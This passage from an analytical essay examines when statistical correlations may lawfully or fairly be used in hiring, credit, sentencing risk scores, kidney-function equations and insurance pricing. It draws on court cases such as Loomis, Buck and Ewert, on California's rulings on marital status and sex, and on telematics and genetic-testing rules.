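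If "job related" means only that a hiring model's predictions correlate with performance, a model built by searching for such correlations will almost automatically qualify. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim argues that an employer whose model disadvantages a protected group should have to show that it is both statistically valid and substantively meaningful. This would include examining whether biased or incomplete data had produced the correlation. Her proposal resembles Grimmelmann and Westreich's demand for an explanation in their Zootopia judgment, but Kim puts more emphasis on how the employer built the model.

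Her concern is clearest when the performance data are unfair. Suppose men and women do equally good work but supervisors rate men higher, and more men than women list football as a hobby. Listing football will then correlate with higher ratings. Validating the model against next year's ratings will confirm the correlation, because the same supervisors will supply them. A lender is in a better position because a missed payment does not depend on a supervisor's opinion.

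### Credit checks on job applicants

Credit history predicts loan defaults and insurance claims, but the evidence that it predicts how people behave at work is much thinner. In 2010 a representative of the credit bureau TransUnion told Oregon legislators that the company had no research showing a correlation between credit reports and either job performance or fraud. In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues compared employees' credit scores with their supervisors' ratings. Employees with higher scores were more conscientious and performed their tasks better, which gives some support to the insurers' theory about careful people. But the scores did not predict misconduct at work, and preventing theft and fraud is one of the main reasons employers give for checking credit.

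Oregon banned most employers from using credit histories that year. In 2006 its voters had rejected a ban on credit scoring in insurance. Both decisions are defensible on the evidence, because insurers had shown that scores predicted claims, while TransUnion could not show that credit reports predicted anything about employees. The consequences also differ, since a driver with poor credit pays more for insurance, but a job applicant may lose the income needed to repair it.

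Banning credit checks in hiring can harm the people it is meant to protect. The economists Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found in *Deleting a Signal* that state bans reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by roughly 7 to 15 per cent. One explanation is that employers without credit reports relied more on other signals that were less accurate for Black applicants. The finding does not show that credit reports measure ability well.

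Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has nearly stopped. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then instructed its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of that September. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue, and the employer must still show that its test is job related. But applicants now have to find the data and pay for the statisticians themselves. Even the commission had trouble producing reliable data. In 2014 it lost a lawsuit over credit checks at the education company Kaplan because it had estimated applicants' race by having people look at their driving licence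 photographs, a method the court considered unreliable. The case ended without a ruling on whether credit history predicts anything about employees.

### Risk scores in sentencing

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, had rated Loomis high risk, and the judge had seen its report. Loomis objected that the company kept its method secret and that the program took sex into account.

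The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Men reoffend more often than women, and the court reasoned that a program that ignored this would be less accurate. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with the same criminal record are men, and that 40 per cent of these men and 25 per cent of the women reoffend. A score that ignored sex would give everybody a risk of 37 per cent, 3 points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women. The court concluded that using sex to improve accuracy served defendants as well as the justice system, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

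But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required every report to warn them that the score describes groups, not individuals. This compromise is awkward, because a judge who may consider the score but may not let it affect the length of a sentence has little reason to look at it. The court did allow judges to use it for some other decisions, such as whether someone can be supervised safely outside prison.

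Seven months later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a prediction based on race in *Buck v. Davis* (2017). A Texas jury could sentence Duane Buck to death only if it found him likely to commit more violence. A psychologist called by Buck's own lawyer told the jury that being Black was statistically associated with violence, although he thought Buck was, on balance, unlikely to be dangerous. The Court ruled for Buck by six votes to two, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law "punishes people for what they do, not who they are".

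Roberts did not examine the statistics, and better ones would have made no difference. But the principle seems to apply beyond Buck's case, since sex is also part of who people are, and *Loomis* allowed it in a risk score. The two decisions are easier to reconcile by their facts than by that principle. Buck's jury heard race offered as direct evidence of dangerousness when deciding whether he should be executed, while the judge in *Loomis* saw a score in which sex was one input.

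Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin estimated in 2018 that age accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in the COMPAS risk score for violent reoffending. Younger people received higher risk scores. Yet courts often treat youth as a reason to blame someone less. An 18-year-old's age can therefore support a longer sentence because it predicts reoffending, and a shorter one because it reduces blame. Car insurers don't face this conflict, because a young driver's premium is not supposed to express blame.

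The law professor Sonja Starr opposes most uses of such risk scores. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), she argues that adding prison time because of someone's sex, poverty or family background violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Her other main objection is that a judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how much a longer sentence would reduce the risk, and the scores do not estimate that causal effect.

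| Defendant | Chance of reoffending after a short sentence | Chance after a longer sentence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| B | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

In this invented example, A gets the longer sentence because of the score, although a longer sentence would change B's behaviour three times as much. Starr's argument is weaker if the aim is only to keep dangerous people locked up, because a prediction is enough for that purpose and A is more likely than B to offend during any period of freedom. The argument applies to sentences meant to deter or reform, where a judge needs to know how prison itself affects behaviour, even if every factor in the score is a proven cause of crime.

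### Race and sex in the kidney equation

Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The causes run like this:

kidney function → creatinine ← muscle

A high creatinine level may mean failing kidneys or just a lot of muscle. Age and sex improve the estimate of kidney function because they are related to muscle. They can do this without causing kidney disease, since the doctor is working back from an effect, the creatinine level, to one of its causes.

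In 1999 researchers developing an equation to estimate kidney function used data from a trial of 1,628 kidney patients. They found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants with the same measured kidney function. They added a multiplier for Black patients and suggested that greater average muscle mass explained the difference. An improved equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. The correlation was real in these data, but later evidence weakened the explanation. In 2021 Chi-yuan Hsu and colleagues reported that the difference remained after they accounted for body composition.

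The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. Americans can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). A Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level as a white patient at that threshold had an estimate of 23.2. If that estimate then fell by 2 points a year, the Black patient would have qualified about 19 months later. Yet Black Americans are at least three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure.

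In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. For creatinine above the normal range, it is

kidney function = 142 × (creatinine / κ)<sup>−1.2</sup> × 0.9938<sup>age</sup> × 1.012 if female

where κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared the old and new equations with direct measurements in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021). The table shows the median error for each group.

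| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the race multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation, which omits race, has about as large an error for Black patients as before but in the opposite direction, and a larger error for everyone else. The gap between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 points to 7.5. Refitting the equation mainly divided that gap between the two groups, whereas deleting the race multiplier without refitting would have left nearly all of it with Black patients.

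An estimate of kidney function that is too low can help a patient get an earlier referral or a place on the transplant list, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. From January 2023, American transplant hospitals had to find Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and restore their lost waiting time. By March 2024, the Associated Press reported, more than 14,300 people had received credit for an average of two years of waiting time. Because donated kidneys are scarce, this also moved them ahead of other patients.

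The 2021 equation kept sex, although sex affects the result more than race did. At the same age and high creatinine level, it gives a woman an estimate of kidney function about 25 per cent lower than a man's. Defenders of keeping sex can point out that muscle mass differs more clearly and consistently between the sexes than between racial groups. Race is also a poor guide to anyone's biology, and the old equation offered no sensible way to classify a patient with one Black and one white parent. But sex is still a proxy for muscle mass, and it will mislead doctors about a very muscular woman or a frail man. Blood levels of another substance, cystatin C, depend much less on muscle. In 2023 Hans Pottel and colleagues published an equation based on cystatin C that uses neither race nor sex and performs about as well as the alternatives. If laboratories made that test routine, doctors would have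 less reason to keep sex in the calculation.

### Who bears the error

The table shows roughly where American decision-makers may use five of these factors.

| Factor | Car insurance | Lending | Hiring | Sentencing scores | Kidney equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | No | No | No | Until 2021 |
| Sex | In many states | No | Rarely | Some | Yes |
| Age | In most states | Yes, but not against people of 62 or over | Not against people of 40 or over | Most | Yes |
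| Marital status | In most states | No | In some states | Some | No |
| Credit history | In most states | Yes | In most states | Some ask about finances | No |

Whether people can control a factor explains little of this pattern. Nobody can change their age, yet it appears in some form in nearly every column, and lenders must ignore marital status even though people can change it. Control matters most when a decision is supposed to reflect what someone deserves. A defendant who gets a longer sentence for being young and poor has an obvious complaint, but a patient has no reason to resent an equation for using her age, because the result does not punish her for it.

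Doctors and patients also share a reason to want accuracy, since a wrong estimate in either direction can harm the patient. In lending and hiring, the two sides bear different losses from a mistake. A bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses some interest, but the borrower may lose a house. That is a good reason to hold a correlation to a higher standard in lending than in medicine, and it makes the stage that the CFPB removed more valuable than its cost to lenders might suggest. This reasoning is weaker for the kidney equation, because when patients compete for scarce organs, an error that helps one harms another.

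Some mistakes are much harder to discover than others. Researchers can measure a patient's kidney function directly and find out how far off the equation used to estimate it was. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. An employer never sees the work of applicants it rejected, and a prisoner cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble if released earlier. In these cases a correlation can look sound for years because the people who would have disproved it never got the loan, the job or the shorter sentence.

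## Why the answer changes over time and from place to place

A correlation can stop counting as a cause even though it still predicts well. California's regulators have banned marital status as a rating factor, allowed it again and proposed a second ban, all under the same legal test. The answer may change because people explain a correlation differently, or because officials reconsider it although the law has not changed. The correlation may also fail in a new population, or somebody may find a way to measure the behaviour it stood in for. Two societies may agree on all the facts but want different things from insurance.

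### Race in life insurance

In 1881 the Prudential, which sold small life policies to working families, cut the benefits of its Black customers by a third without lowering their premiums. Each dollar of cover therefore cost them 50 per cent more than it cost white customers. The company justified this by saying that Black Americans died younger. Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature, led a campaign against such practices. In 1884 the state passed a law prohibiting "any distinction or discrimination between white persons and colored persons" in life insurance premiums (quoted in Barry and Charpentier).

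The historian Dan Bouk describes the debate in *How Our Days Became Numbered* (2015). Opponents of the law cited mortality statistics. Its supporters replied that figures from the era of slavery were a poor guide to how long free people would live, an argument that did not require them to dispute the correlation.

Frederick Hoffman wrote *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896) in response to laws of this kind, which were meant to give Black customers equal terms. He compiled death rates, attributed the difference between the races to inborn traits and expected the Black population to dwindle. He argued that it would be statistically unfair to insure both races at the same price. According to Barry and Charpentier, he concluded that a company could comply with the law only by refusing Black customers altogether.

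Two Black scholars replied in 1897. Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, argued that faulty censuses accounted for much of the slowdown in Black population growth that Hoffman had reported. W. E. B. Du Bois pointed out that Naples, Budapest and several other European cities had recently had death rates as high as those of Black people in American cities. This showed that living conditions could produce such rates without any racial trait, but not that they had done so in America. Testing that would require comparing Black and white Americans who lived in similar conditions, and Du Bois argued in a 1906 study that most of the difference would then disappear.

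The rival explanations can be drawn like this:

inborn traits → early death

unequal treatment → poor housing and work → early death

Both explanations fitted the death rates of 1896 but implied different futures. The census counted about 7.5 million Black Americans in 1890 and 9.8 million in 1910, so the population was not dwindling. In 1900, life expectancy at birth was about 48 years for white Americans and 33 for Black Americans. By 2019 it was about 79 and 75. The gap had narrowed from 15 years to four, which is hard to explain if the difference was inborn.

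Insurers stopped pricing by race only partly because of better evidence. Most had given up separate rates by the mid-1960s, when race still predicted death, with white Americans living about seven years longer on average than Black Americans. An insurer could have accepted Du Bois's explanation and kept the surcharge, because bad housing shortens lives just as an inherited weakness would. But his explanation made the surcharge much harder to defend, because insurers would be charging Black customers for the effects of how other Americans had treated them. Some companies still went on collecting the old premiums. In 2000, American General agreed to a $206 million settlement over burial policies that it or its predecessors had sold to Black customers at higher prices.

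### Redlining

Insurers that could no longer ask about race could still ask for an address. Barry and Charpentier describe how insurers and other financial companies began to mark off districts by the race of their residents, a practice called redlining. A survey for the federal government in the 1960s found that many of these companies refused to serve areas where most residents were Black.

Insurers could defend a boundary by pointing to old wiring, arson or riots, and some of the districts really were riskier. But their refusals could also create the risk that they cited. A bank will rarely lend on a house that nobody will insure, and an owner who cannot borrow may be unable to repair it:

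refusal to insure → no mortgages → neglected buildings → more fires

Suppose houses in a district cost $100 a year in fire claims when insurers withdraw. Ten years later, the wiring is worse and the cost has risen to $180. An insurer that checks the figures will find that the district is now dangerous and conclude that it was right to leave. The address predicts fires accurately, and the bad wiring is a plausible explanation, but that explanation leaves out the insurers' withdrawal.

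A presidential panel led by Richard Hughes, the governor of New Jersey, investigated the problem after the riots of 1967. Congress responded in 1968 by supporting state schemes known as FAIR plans. Under these plans, an owner could have a property inspected, and insurers in effect had to assess the building itself rather than refuse insurance merely because of the neighbourhood.

Higher prices in minority districts have persisted after insurers stopped refusing outright to cover them. Barry and Charpentier cite a 2017 analysis by Jeff Larson and colleagues, which found that car liability premiums were 10 per cent higher on average in zip codes associated with minority populations. That figure alone does not establish proxy discrimination, because claims may also be higher there. Huang and Hooker's test checks for proxy discrimination more directly because it adjusts for an area's losses.

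### Marital status under Proposition 103

Four insurance commissioners have applied Proposition 103's requirement of a "substantial relationship to the risk of loss" to marital status and sex, with different results. Justice Tucher, who dissented, recounts the early history in the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Ison v. Lara*.

| Year | Commissioner | Marital status | Sex | Reason given |
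|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | John Garamendi | Banned | Banned | Drivers cannot control them |
| 1996 | Chuck Quackenbush | Allowed | Allowed | Using marital status is not unfair discrimination under the Unruh Act |
| 2019 | Dave Jones | Allowed | Banned | Drivers cannot control sex, and its link with losses has become doubtful |
| 2026 | Ricardo Lara | Ban proposed | Banned | Marital status has nothing to do with how people drive |

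In Tucher's account, neither Garamendi nor Quackenbush relied on new figures about crashes. They could still disagree because the substantial relationship is only a minimum requirement, and the commissioner may reject a factor that meets it. Insurers can therefore prove every year that single people claim more often and still lose the right to use marital status as a factor when a new commissioner takes office.

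All three judges in *Ison* accepted that the 1996 regulation was valid when Quackenbush adopted it. They also agreed that Proposition 103 requires insurers to obey the state's civil rights laws, including later amendments such as the 2005 one protecting marital status. They disagreed about a clause under which the Act confers no right that is "conditioned or limited by law". The majority held that a regulation counts as law, and that the Act had to give way to this one because it dealt specifically with insurance prices and was already in force. Tucher replied that the commissioner's power to make the regulation came from Proposition 103, which itself requires insurers to obey the Act.

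Lara's lawyers also argued that insurers had a legitimate business reason for the surcharge, because the figures supported it. The majority did not decide this point, but Tucher rejected it. She relied on a 1985 case in which California's Supreme Court ruled against a nightclub that gave women a discount, even though "Ladies' Night" brought in more money than any other night. On her reading, a business may offer such reasons only when it distinguishes between people by a trait the Act does not list. If she is right, the 2005 amendment made the insurers' evidence irrelevant, even though it did not change how single people drive.

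In *Car insurers can set higher rates for drivers who are unmarried*, Egelko overstated the role of the statistics by reporting that the insurers won because evidence shows that unmarried drivers have more accidents. Ison had conceded the correlation, and if the majority had read the clause as Tucher did, it would presumably have struck down the regulation however good the figures were.

Lara defended the regulation in court even though his own department had already warned insurers about proxy discrimination and reminded them that the Unruh Act protects marital status (California Department of Insurance, 2022). The judges gave the warning no weight. The September 2026 proposal shows that he did not need a court's permission to end the practice. His last term ends in January 2027, so his successor may have to decide whether to complete the ban.

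### Why California stopped pricing by sex

The 2019 ban on pricing by sex was supported by more evidence than the proposal on marital status. The California Department of Insurance's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2018) argued that sex no longer appeared to have a substantial relationship to losses. Some companies had found that women were the higher risk and others that men were, and the effect seemed to vary by location. Insurers said that mobile phones had become one of the main causes of additional crashes, and men and women did not differ in their experience of distracted driving. Consumer Watchdog cites tests in which GEICO almost always treated women as the higher risk, while State Farm almost never did.

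The department estimated what would happen if each insurer replaced its separate prices with their average. It used filings from 17 companies that together held 64 per cent of the market.

| Years of driving experience | Change for women | Change for men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +6.0% | −5.4% |
| 4 to 8 | +2.8% | −2.6% |
| 9 or more | −0.7% | +0.7% |
| All drivers | −0.1% | +0.1% |

The top row does not confirm that sex had stopped mattering, although the bottom row seems to. If a common price is 6.0 per cent above what new women drivers were paying and 5.4 per cent below what new men were paying, the men had been paying about 12 per cent more than the women. Among experienced drivers, women paid slightly more, and there are so many experienced drivers that the differences nearly cancel out. Averaging across companies has a similar effect. If one company charges women 10 per cent more and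 another charges men 10 per cent more, the average difference is close to zero even though both use sex heavily.

These figures also measure prices rather than claims, so they cannot show directly whether the relationship between sex and losses had weakened. The evidence gave the department good reason to doubt that sex has one stable effect on crashes, but it did not show that sex was useless for pricing a driver with a year's experience. Young women paid more because of the change.

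The department gave other reasons that had little to do with crashes. From January 2019 Californians could choose "nonbinary" on their driving licences, and insurers had no claims history for pricing these drivers' policies. Someone suggested using two categories, male and non-male, but the department thought the non-male category would combine people with very different risks. It also cited the American Academy of Actuaries' principle that a classification should be acceptable to the public and reflect the values of the society where it is used.

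At a meeting in October 2018, representatives of insurers and consumer groups raised concerns about the proposal. The objections that seem to have come from insurers were mostly practical: sex had been a rating factor for 30 years, reprogramming would be difficult, some customers' prices might jump, and companies that complied early could lose business to those that did not. The department answered the last objection by giving every company the same deadline. Insurers could have made a stronger case from the department's figures for new drivers.

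When the ban took effect, Jones emphasised control rather than evidence, saying in the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates* (2019) that prices should depend on factors "within a driver's control". Garamendi had given essentially the same reason 25 years earlier. But Proposition 103 obliges insurers to use years of driving experience, which new drivers cannot control either, since they can gain them only with time.

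### When a correlation does not travel

The disagreement between GEICO and State Farm illustrates Nancy Cartwright's point that a regularity can disappear when the circumstances behind it change.

Suppose half the prisoners released in a city are impulsive. Half of the impulsive prisoners reoffend, compared with a tenth of the others. Jobs are available, but impulsive people have trouble keeping them, so 80 per cent of them are unemployed, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Unemployment itself has no effect on crime in this example. In a remote district, the prisoners are exactly like those in the city, but work is so scarce that 90 per cent of both types are unemployed.

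| | City | Remote district |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people who reoffend | 42% | 30% |
| Employed people who reoffend | 18% | 30% |

A tool built on the city's records would give an unemployed person a risk of 42 per cent. In the remote district, that would be 12 points too high for the nine in ten people who are unemployed, and the tool's estimate for the few with jobs would be 12 points too low. People there are no more dangerous than people in the city, but unemployment there does not indicate whether a person is impulsive.

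Canada's Supreme Court considered this problem in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The prison service had assessed him with five psychological and statistical tools that estimate psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody knew whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

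The court held, by seven votes to two, that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without finding out whether the concern was justified. The two dissenting judges thought that this duty covered the accuracy of the prison's records, not the scientific validity of its tests.

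The court did not find that the tools were wrong about Indigenous prisoners, and Ewert lost his constitutional claims partly because he had not shown that they overestimated the risk. The prison service could meet its duty by testing the tools on Indigenous prisoners and changing or dropping any that failed, without having to explain why the factors predicted crime. This seems the right remedy for a correlation used in a new population. A causal explanation might suggest where a tool will fail, as it does for unemployment in the example, but only results from the new population can confirm that it does.

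Placing the burden on the prison service was just as important. The service lost *Ewert* because it had not done the research. An individual prisoner cannot run a study of reoffending, and an institution has little reason to run one if it loses nothing by not knowing the results. Justice McLachlin had made a similar point about insurers in the *Zurich* case.

Populations can differ as much between two times as between two places. A factor that once identified careful drivers may do so less well after their habits change, even if the original study had no mistakes.

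### Recording how people drive

Proxies are most useful when the real behaviour is hard to observe. Telematics, which records driving through a phone or a device in the car, makes much of that behaviour observable.

This technology allowed researchers to test the argument that women had lower claims in the 1980s because they drove less. In 2016 Mercedes Ayuso, Montserrat Guillen and Ana María Pérez-Marín studied young Spanish drivers whose insurer recorded their journeys. Sex predicted how soon a driver would have an at-fault accident, but its effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the average distance driven each day. This does not prove that no effect remains, and young people who accept a tracking device may not be typical. Still, the study is much better evidence for the plaintiffs' explanation than anyone had when they went to court.

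California lets insurers use a device to verify mileage but not to judge how well someone drives. It is the only state that disallows the second use, according to *A California car insurance reform that actually makes sense* (Summers, 2026). *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies* (Darmiento, 2026) reports that a bill to permit it for drivers who consented failed at the end of the 2026 legislative session. Insurers must still rely on a points system based on traffic violations and at-fault accidents, so someone who speeds every day without being caught gets no points for it.

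Lara had said that the price of insurance "should be based on how you drive", yet his department opposed the bill for reasons unrelated to prediction. According to Capitol Weekly, the department feared that insurers could escape responsibility for privacy violations by outside data companies that it does not supervise. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) also opposed the bill, although it accepted that telematics shows some promise for encouraging safer driving. It wanted stronger protection against unfair prices, invasions of privacy and racial bias.

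Darmiento cites figures from Maryland, where telematics lowered the price for 31.2 per cent of the drivers who enrolled in 2023, raised it for 23.6 per cent and left it unchanged for 45.2 per cent. The figures do not include how much prices changed or what happened to people who refused to enrol.

Those who refuse may pay more too. For example, five drivers might have expected costs of $400, $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200, and all pay the average of $800. An insurer then offers to charge anyone who accepts a device their own expected cost. The two drivers with the lowest expected costs accept, which raises the average for the others to $1,000. The $800 driver now has a reason to accept, and the average rises to $1,100, which gives the $1,000 driver a reason as well. The last driver pays $1,200. The device was optional at first, but drivers now need it to get a reasonable price, and a safe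 driver who refuses it to protect their privacy will pay as much as a dangerous one.

Telematics also brings new proxies. Driving at night is more dangerous per mile, but one of Kiviat's respondents pointed out that some people drive late because they work nights. In a 2004 federal survey, about 21 per cent of Black full-time workers in the United States worked evenings, nights or other unusual shifts, compared with about 14 per cent of white workers. A surcharge on night driving is therefore likely to have a disparate impact even if it accurately reflects a real danger.

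Hard braking raises a similar problem. A driver on crowded city streets has to brake for pedestrians and double-parked vans that a suburban driver rarely meets. If an insurer does not adjust for the type of road, its braking score will partly measure where customers live and may reproduce some of the old differences between districts. An insurer could remove part of this problem with more detailed data, for example by comparing drivers on the same street at the same hour, but it would have to know even more about where they go.

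Telematics thus weakens the defence that succeeded in *Zurich*, that the insurer had no practical alternative. However, if a society rejects telematics devices because it dislikes surveillance, the alternative is technically feasible but not practical.

### Genetic tests in four countries

Scientific evidence about genes is the same in Toronto and London, but life insurers in the two cities face different rules on using it. A test for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, detects about as certain a cause as insurers ever encounter. If the only issue were whether a correlation is causal, countries should agree on whether insurers may use the test.

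| Country | Use of predictive genetic tests in life insurance |
|---|---|
| Canada | A 2017 Act made it a crime to require a test or its results, or to use results without written consent |
| United Kingdom | Under a 2018 code between the government and insurers, companies may ask only for Huntington's results, for cover above £500,000 |
| Australia | From 2019 the industry limited use to larger policies, and in 2024 the government announced a ban |
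| United States | A 2008 federal Act covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance, which Florida has restricted since 2020 |

Some of the variation reflects what each country's government provides. Britain and Canada pay for most medical treatment out of taxes, so nobody there needs a private insurer's approval to see a doctor. Genetic discrimination could still do serious damage in life insurance, for instance by preventing someone from protecting a family with a mortgage. In the United States, the more urgent danger in 2008 was that people would lose health insurance.

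Countries that restrict insurers' use of genetic tests also want people to take the tests. A woman who learns that she has a high inherited risk of breast cancer can have more frequent scans, but she may avoid the test if she expects an insurer to see the result. This risk to public health is a reason to stop insurers from charging more for a gene even when it does cause cancer, and the reason makes sense only if the gene is a real cause.

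Insurers reply that customers who know their test results will buy more cover. Suppose one customer in 400 has a variant that adds £1,000 a year to the cost of a standard policy. If everybody buys one policy, sharing that cost adds £2.50 to each. If carriers respond to a test by buying ten policies' worth of cover, it adds about £24 to each. Ignoring test results is therefore quite affordable for small policies but may not be for very large ones, which helps explain why Britain and Australia set limits by policy size.

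Canadian and British insurers may still ask about family history, although a parent's illness predicts a customer's mainly because the two may share a gene. The child of someone with Huntington's disease, for example, has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and a test would show with near certainty whether the child had inherited it. A law that prevents insurers from demanding the test leaves them with the less accurate indicator, which is the opposite of what critics of proxies usually want. Customers with a favourable result can volunteer it, at least in Britain, but the more of them do so, the more an insurer can infer about those who don't.

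### Birthplace in Italy

Italian car insurers have set prices using birthplace, a factor that California's regulation explicitly forbids. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Alessandro Fabris and colleagues collected quotes from a price comparison website, changing one fact about an imaginary driver at a time. They found that birthplace directly affected the price, often to the disadvantage of people born abroad or in certain Italian cities. In an extreme case, a driver born in Laos would have paid €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Sex also affected quotes, a decade after the *Test-Achats* ruling.

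An insurer can infer something about the roads people use from where they live, but among people with the same address, birthplace adds nothing to that. A driver born in Laos may have left as a baby, so birthplace is also not reliable evidence that someone learned to drive elsewhere and might have different habits. Very few people in Italy were born in Laos, so no insurer can have enough claims from them to support a price. The Laos surcharge may come from a broader category, such as all distant countries, in which case it does not reflect even a correlation for the drivers born in Laos who pay it.

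Part of what looks like a difference in values between places such as Italy and California may be a difference in who checks insurers' pricing factors. California checks each insurer's list of factors before approving its prices, whereas in Italy academics had to discover the effect by requesting quotes. Fabris and colleagues point out that national and international rules already restricted the use of both birthplace and sex, so we can't infer from this contrast that Italians consider birthplace a fair factor and Californians do not.

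### Better evidence or different values

Historians of insurance have mostly explained these changes by politics. Barry and Charpentier quote Caley Horan, who wrote in *Insurance Era* (2021) that American insurers' categories "reflected changing political trends and social values, and not simply objective realities". They also cite Brian Glenn, who compared the selection of risks to the two-faced Roman god Janus, with statistics on one face and stories on the other. The stories influence which facts a company collects and how it explains the results. But Barry and Charpentier say that insurers do aim at objectivity, within the limits of what people around them accept as true or tolerable.

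One way to separate evidence from values is to ask whether different evidence would have changed a decision. It probably would have changed how life insurers treated smokers, since companies would have had no reason to introduce separate rates if the studies of the 1950s and 1960s had found no excess deaths. Massachusetts would probably have passed its 1884 law even if Hoffman's book had already appeared, since the bill's supporters knew the mortality figures and voted for it anyway. Canada's Parliament did not doubt that genes cause disease, and more accurate tests would if anything have strengthened the case for protecting people who carry those genes.

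California's treatment of sex is harder to classify. Garamendi objected to the factor in 1994, before the department had its figures from 17 companies, so the value judgment came before the evidence. But his view did not prevail in 1996. It prevailed only in 2019, when insurers no longer agreed on which sex was the higher risk. The weaker evidence may have made the ban easier to adopt without being the reason anyone wanted it. Lara's statement cites no such change in the evidence for marital status, which suggests that the case against using that factor rests almost entirely on values.

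Values also influence what evidence people collect. Du Bois looked for an alternative explanation of Black mortality because he rejected Hoffman's conclusion, and Texas studied credit scores because legislators were uneasy about them. The results could still differ from what people expected. Montemayor was suspicious of credit scores at first but came to accept that they predicted claims.

Values may play a smaller part than the histories suggest. Bouk and Horan wrote about race and sex because people fought over them. Insurers have also adopted and abandoned hundreds of factors that no movement cared about, such as the construction of a roof or the model of a car, and they may have decided most of those cases using claims data. The historical record better supports the narrower conclusion that once a factor becomes controversial, evidence that it predicts losses has rarely been enough to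 keep it in use.

### Prices without groups

Controversy requires people who recognise that they have something in common. Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman argue in *The Person of the Category* (2022) that the way a company classifies people affects whether they recognise this. An insurer that puts all women in one class gives them a shared grievance. A credit score breaks each person into separate attributes, so two people with the same score may have nothing else in common. Krippner and Hirschman compare American feminists' campaigns over insurance and credit in the 1970s and conclude that such scores make collective protest harder.

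In *Melting contestation*, Barry and Charpentier extend this concern to machine learning. Methods for making algorithms fair usually begin with a list of groups that are protected because people once protested about how institutions treated them. Barry and Charpentier argue that if every customer receives a personal price and a personal explanation, people will be less likely to see a pattern, and new groups may never form.

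An insurer that uses 50 factors, each with only two values, can distinguish more than a quadrillion kinds of customer, far more than there are people. Someone whose premium rises because of an unusual combination of braking, mileage and postcode will not find a group campaigning for people in the same position.

But the history of credit scoring counts against the strong version of the claim. Credit scores have divided people into attributes for decades, and they have provoked some of the longest disputes in American insurance. Legislators and consumer organisations acted for people with low scores, who did not have to form a group themselves. Researchers found the racial pattern by adding race to the data. The Consumer Federation of America needed only a few quotes to show what GEICO charged an unmarried woman. Opponents of California's telematics bill organised before any Californian had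 received a price based on braking.

These critics could find a pattern because they already knew which groups to look for. Laws and organisations exist for familiar categories such as race, sex and marital status, but not for night-shift workers or people who live on streets where everyone has to brake hard. A regulator could require insurers to report what these customers pay compared with others who have the same claims record, but someone would first have to suspect that they were paying more.
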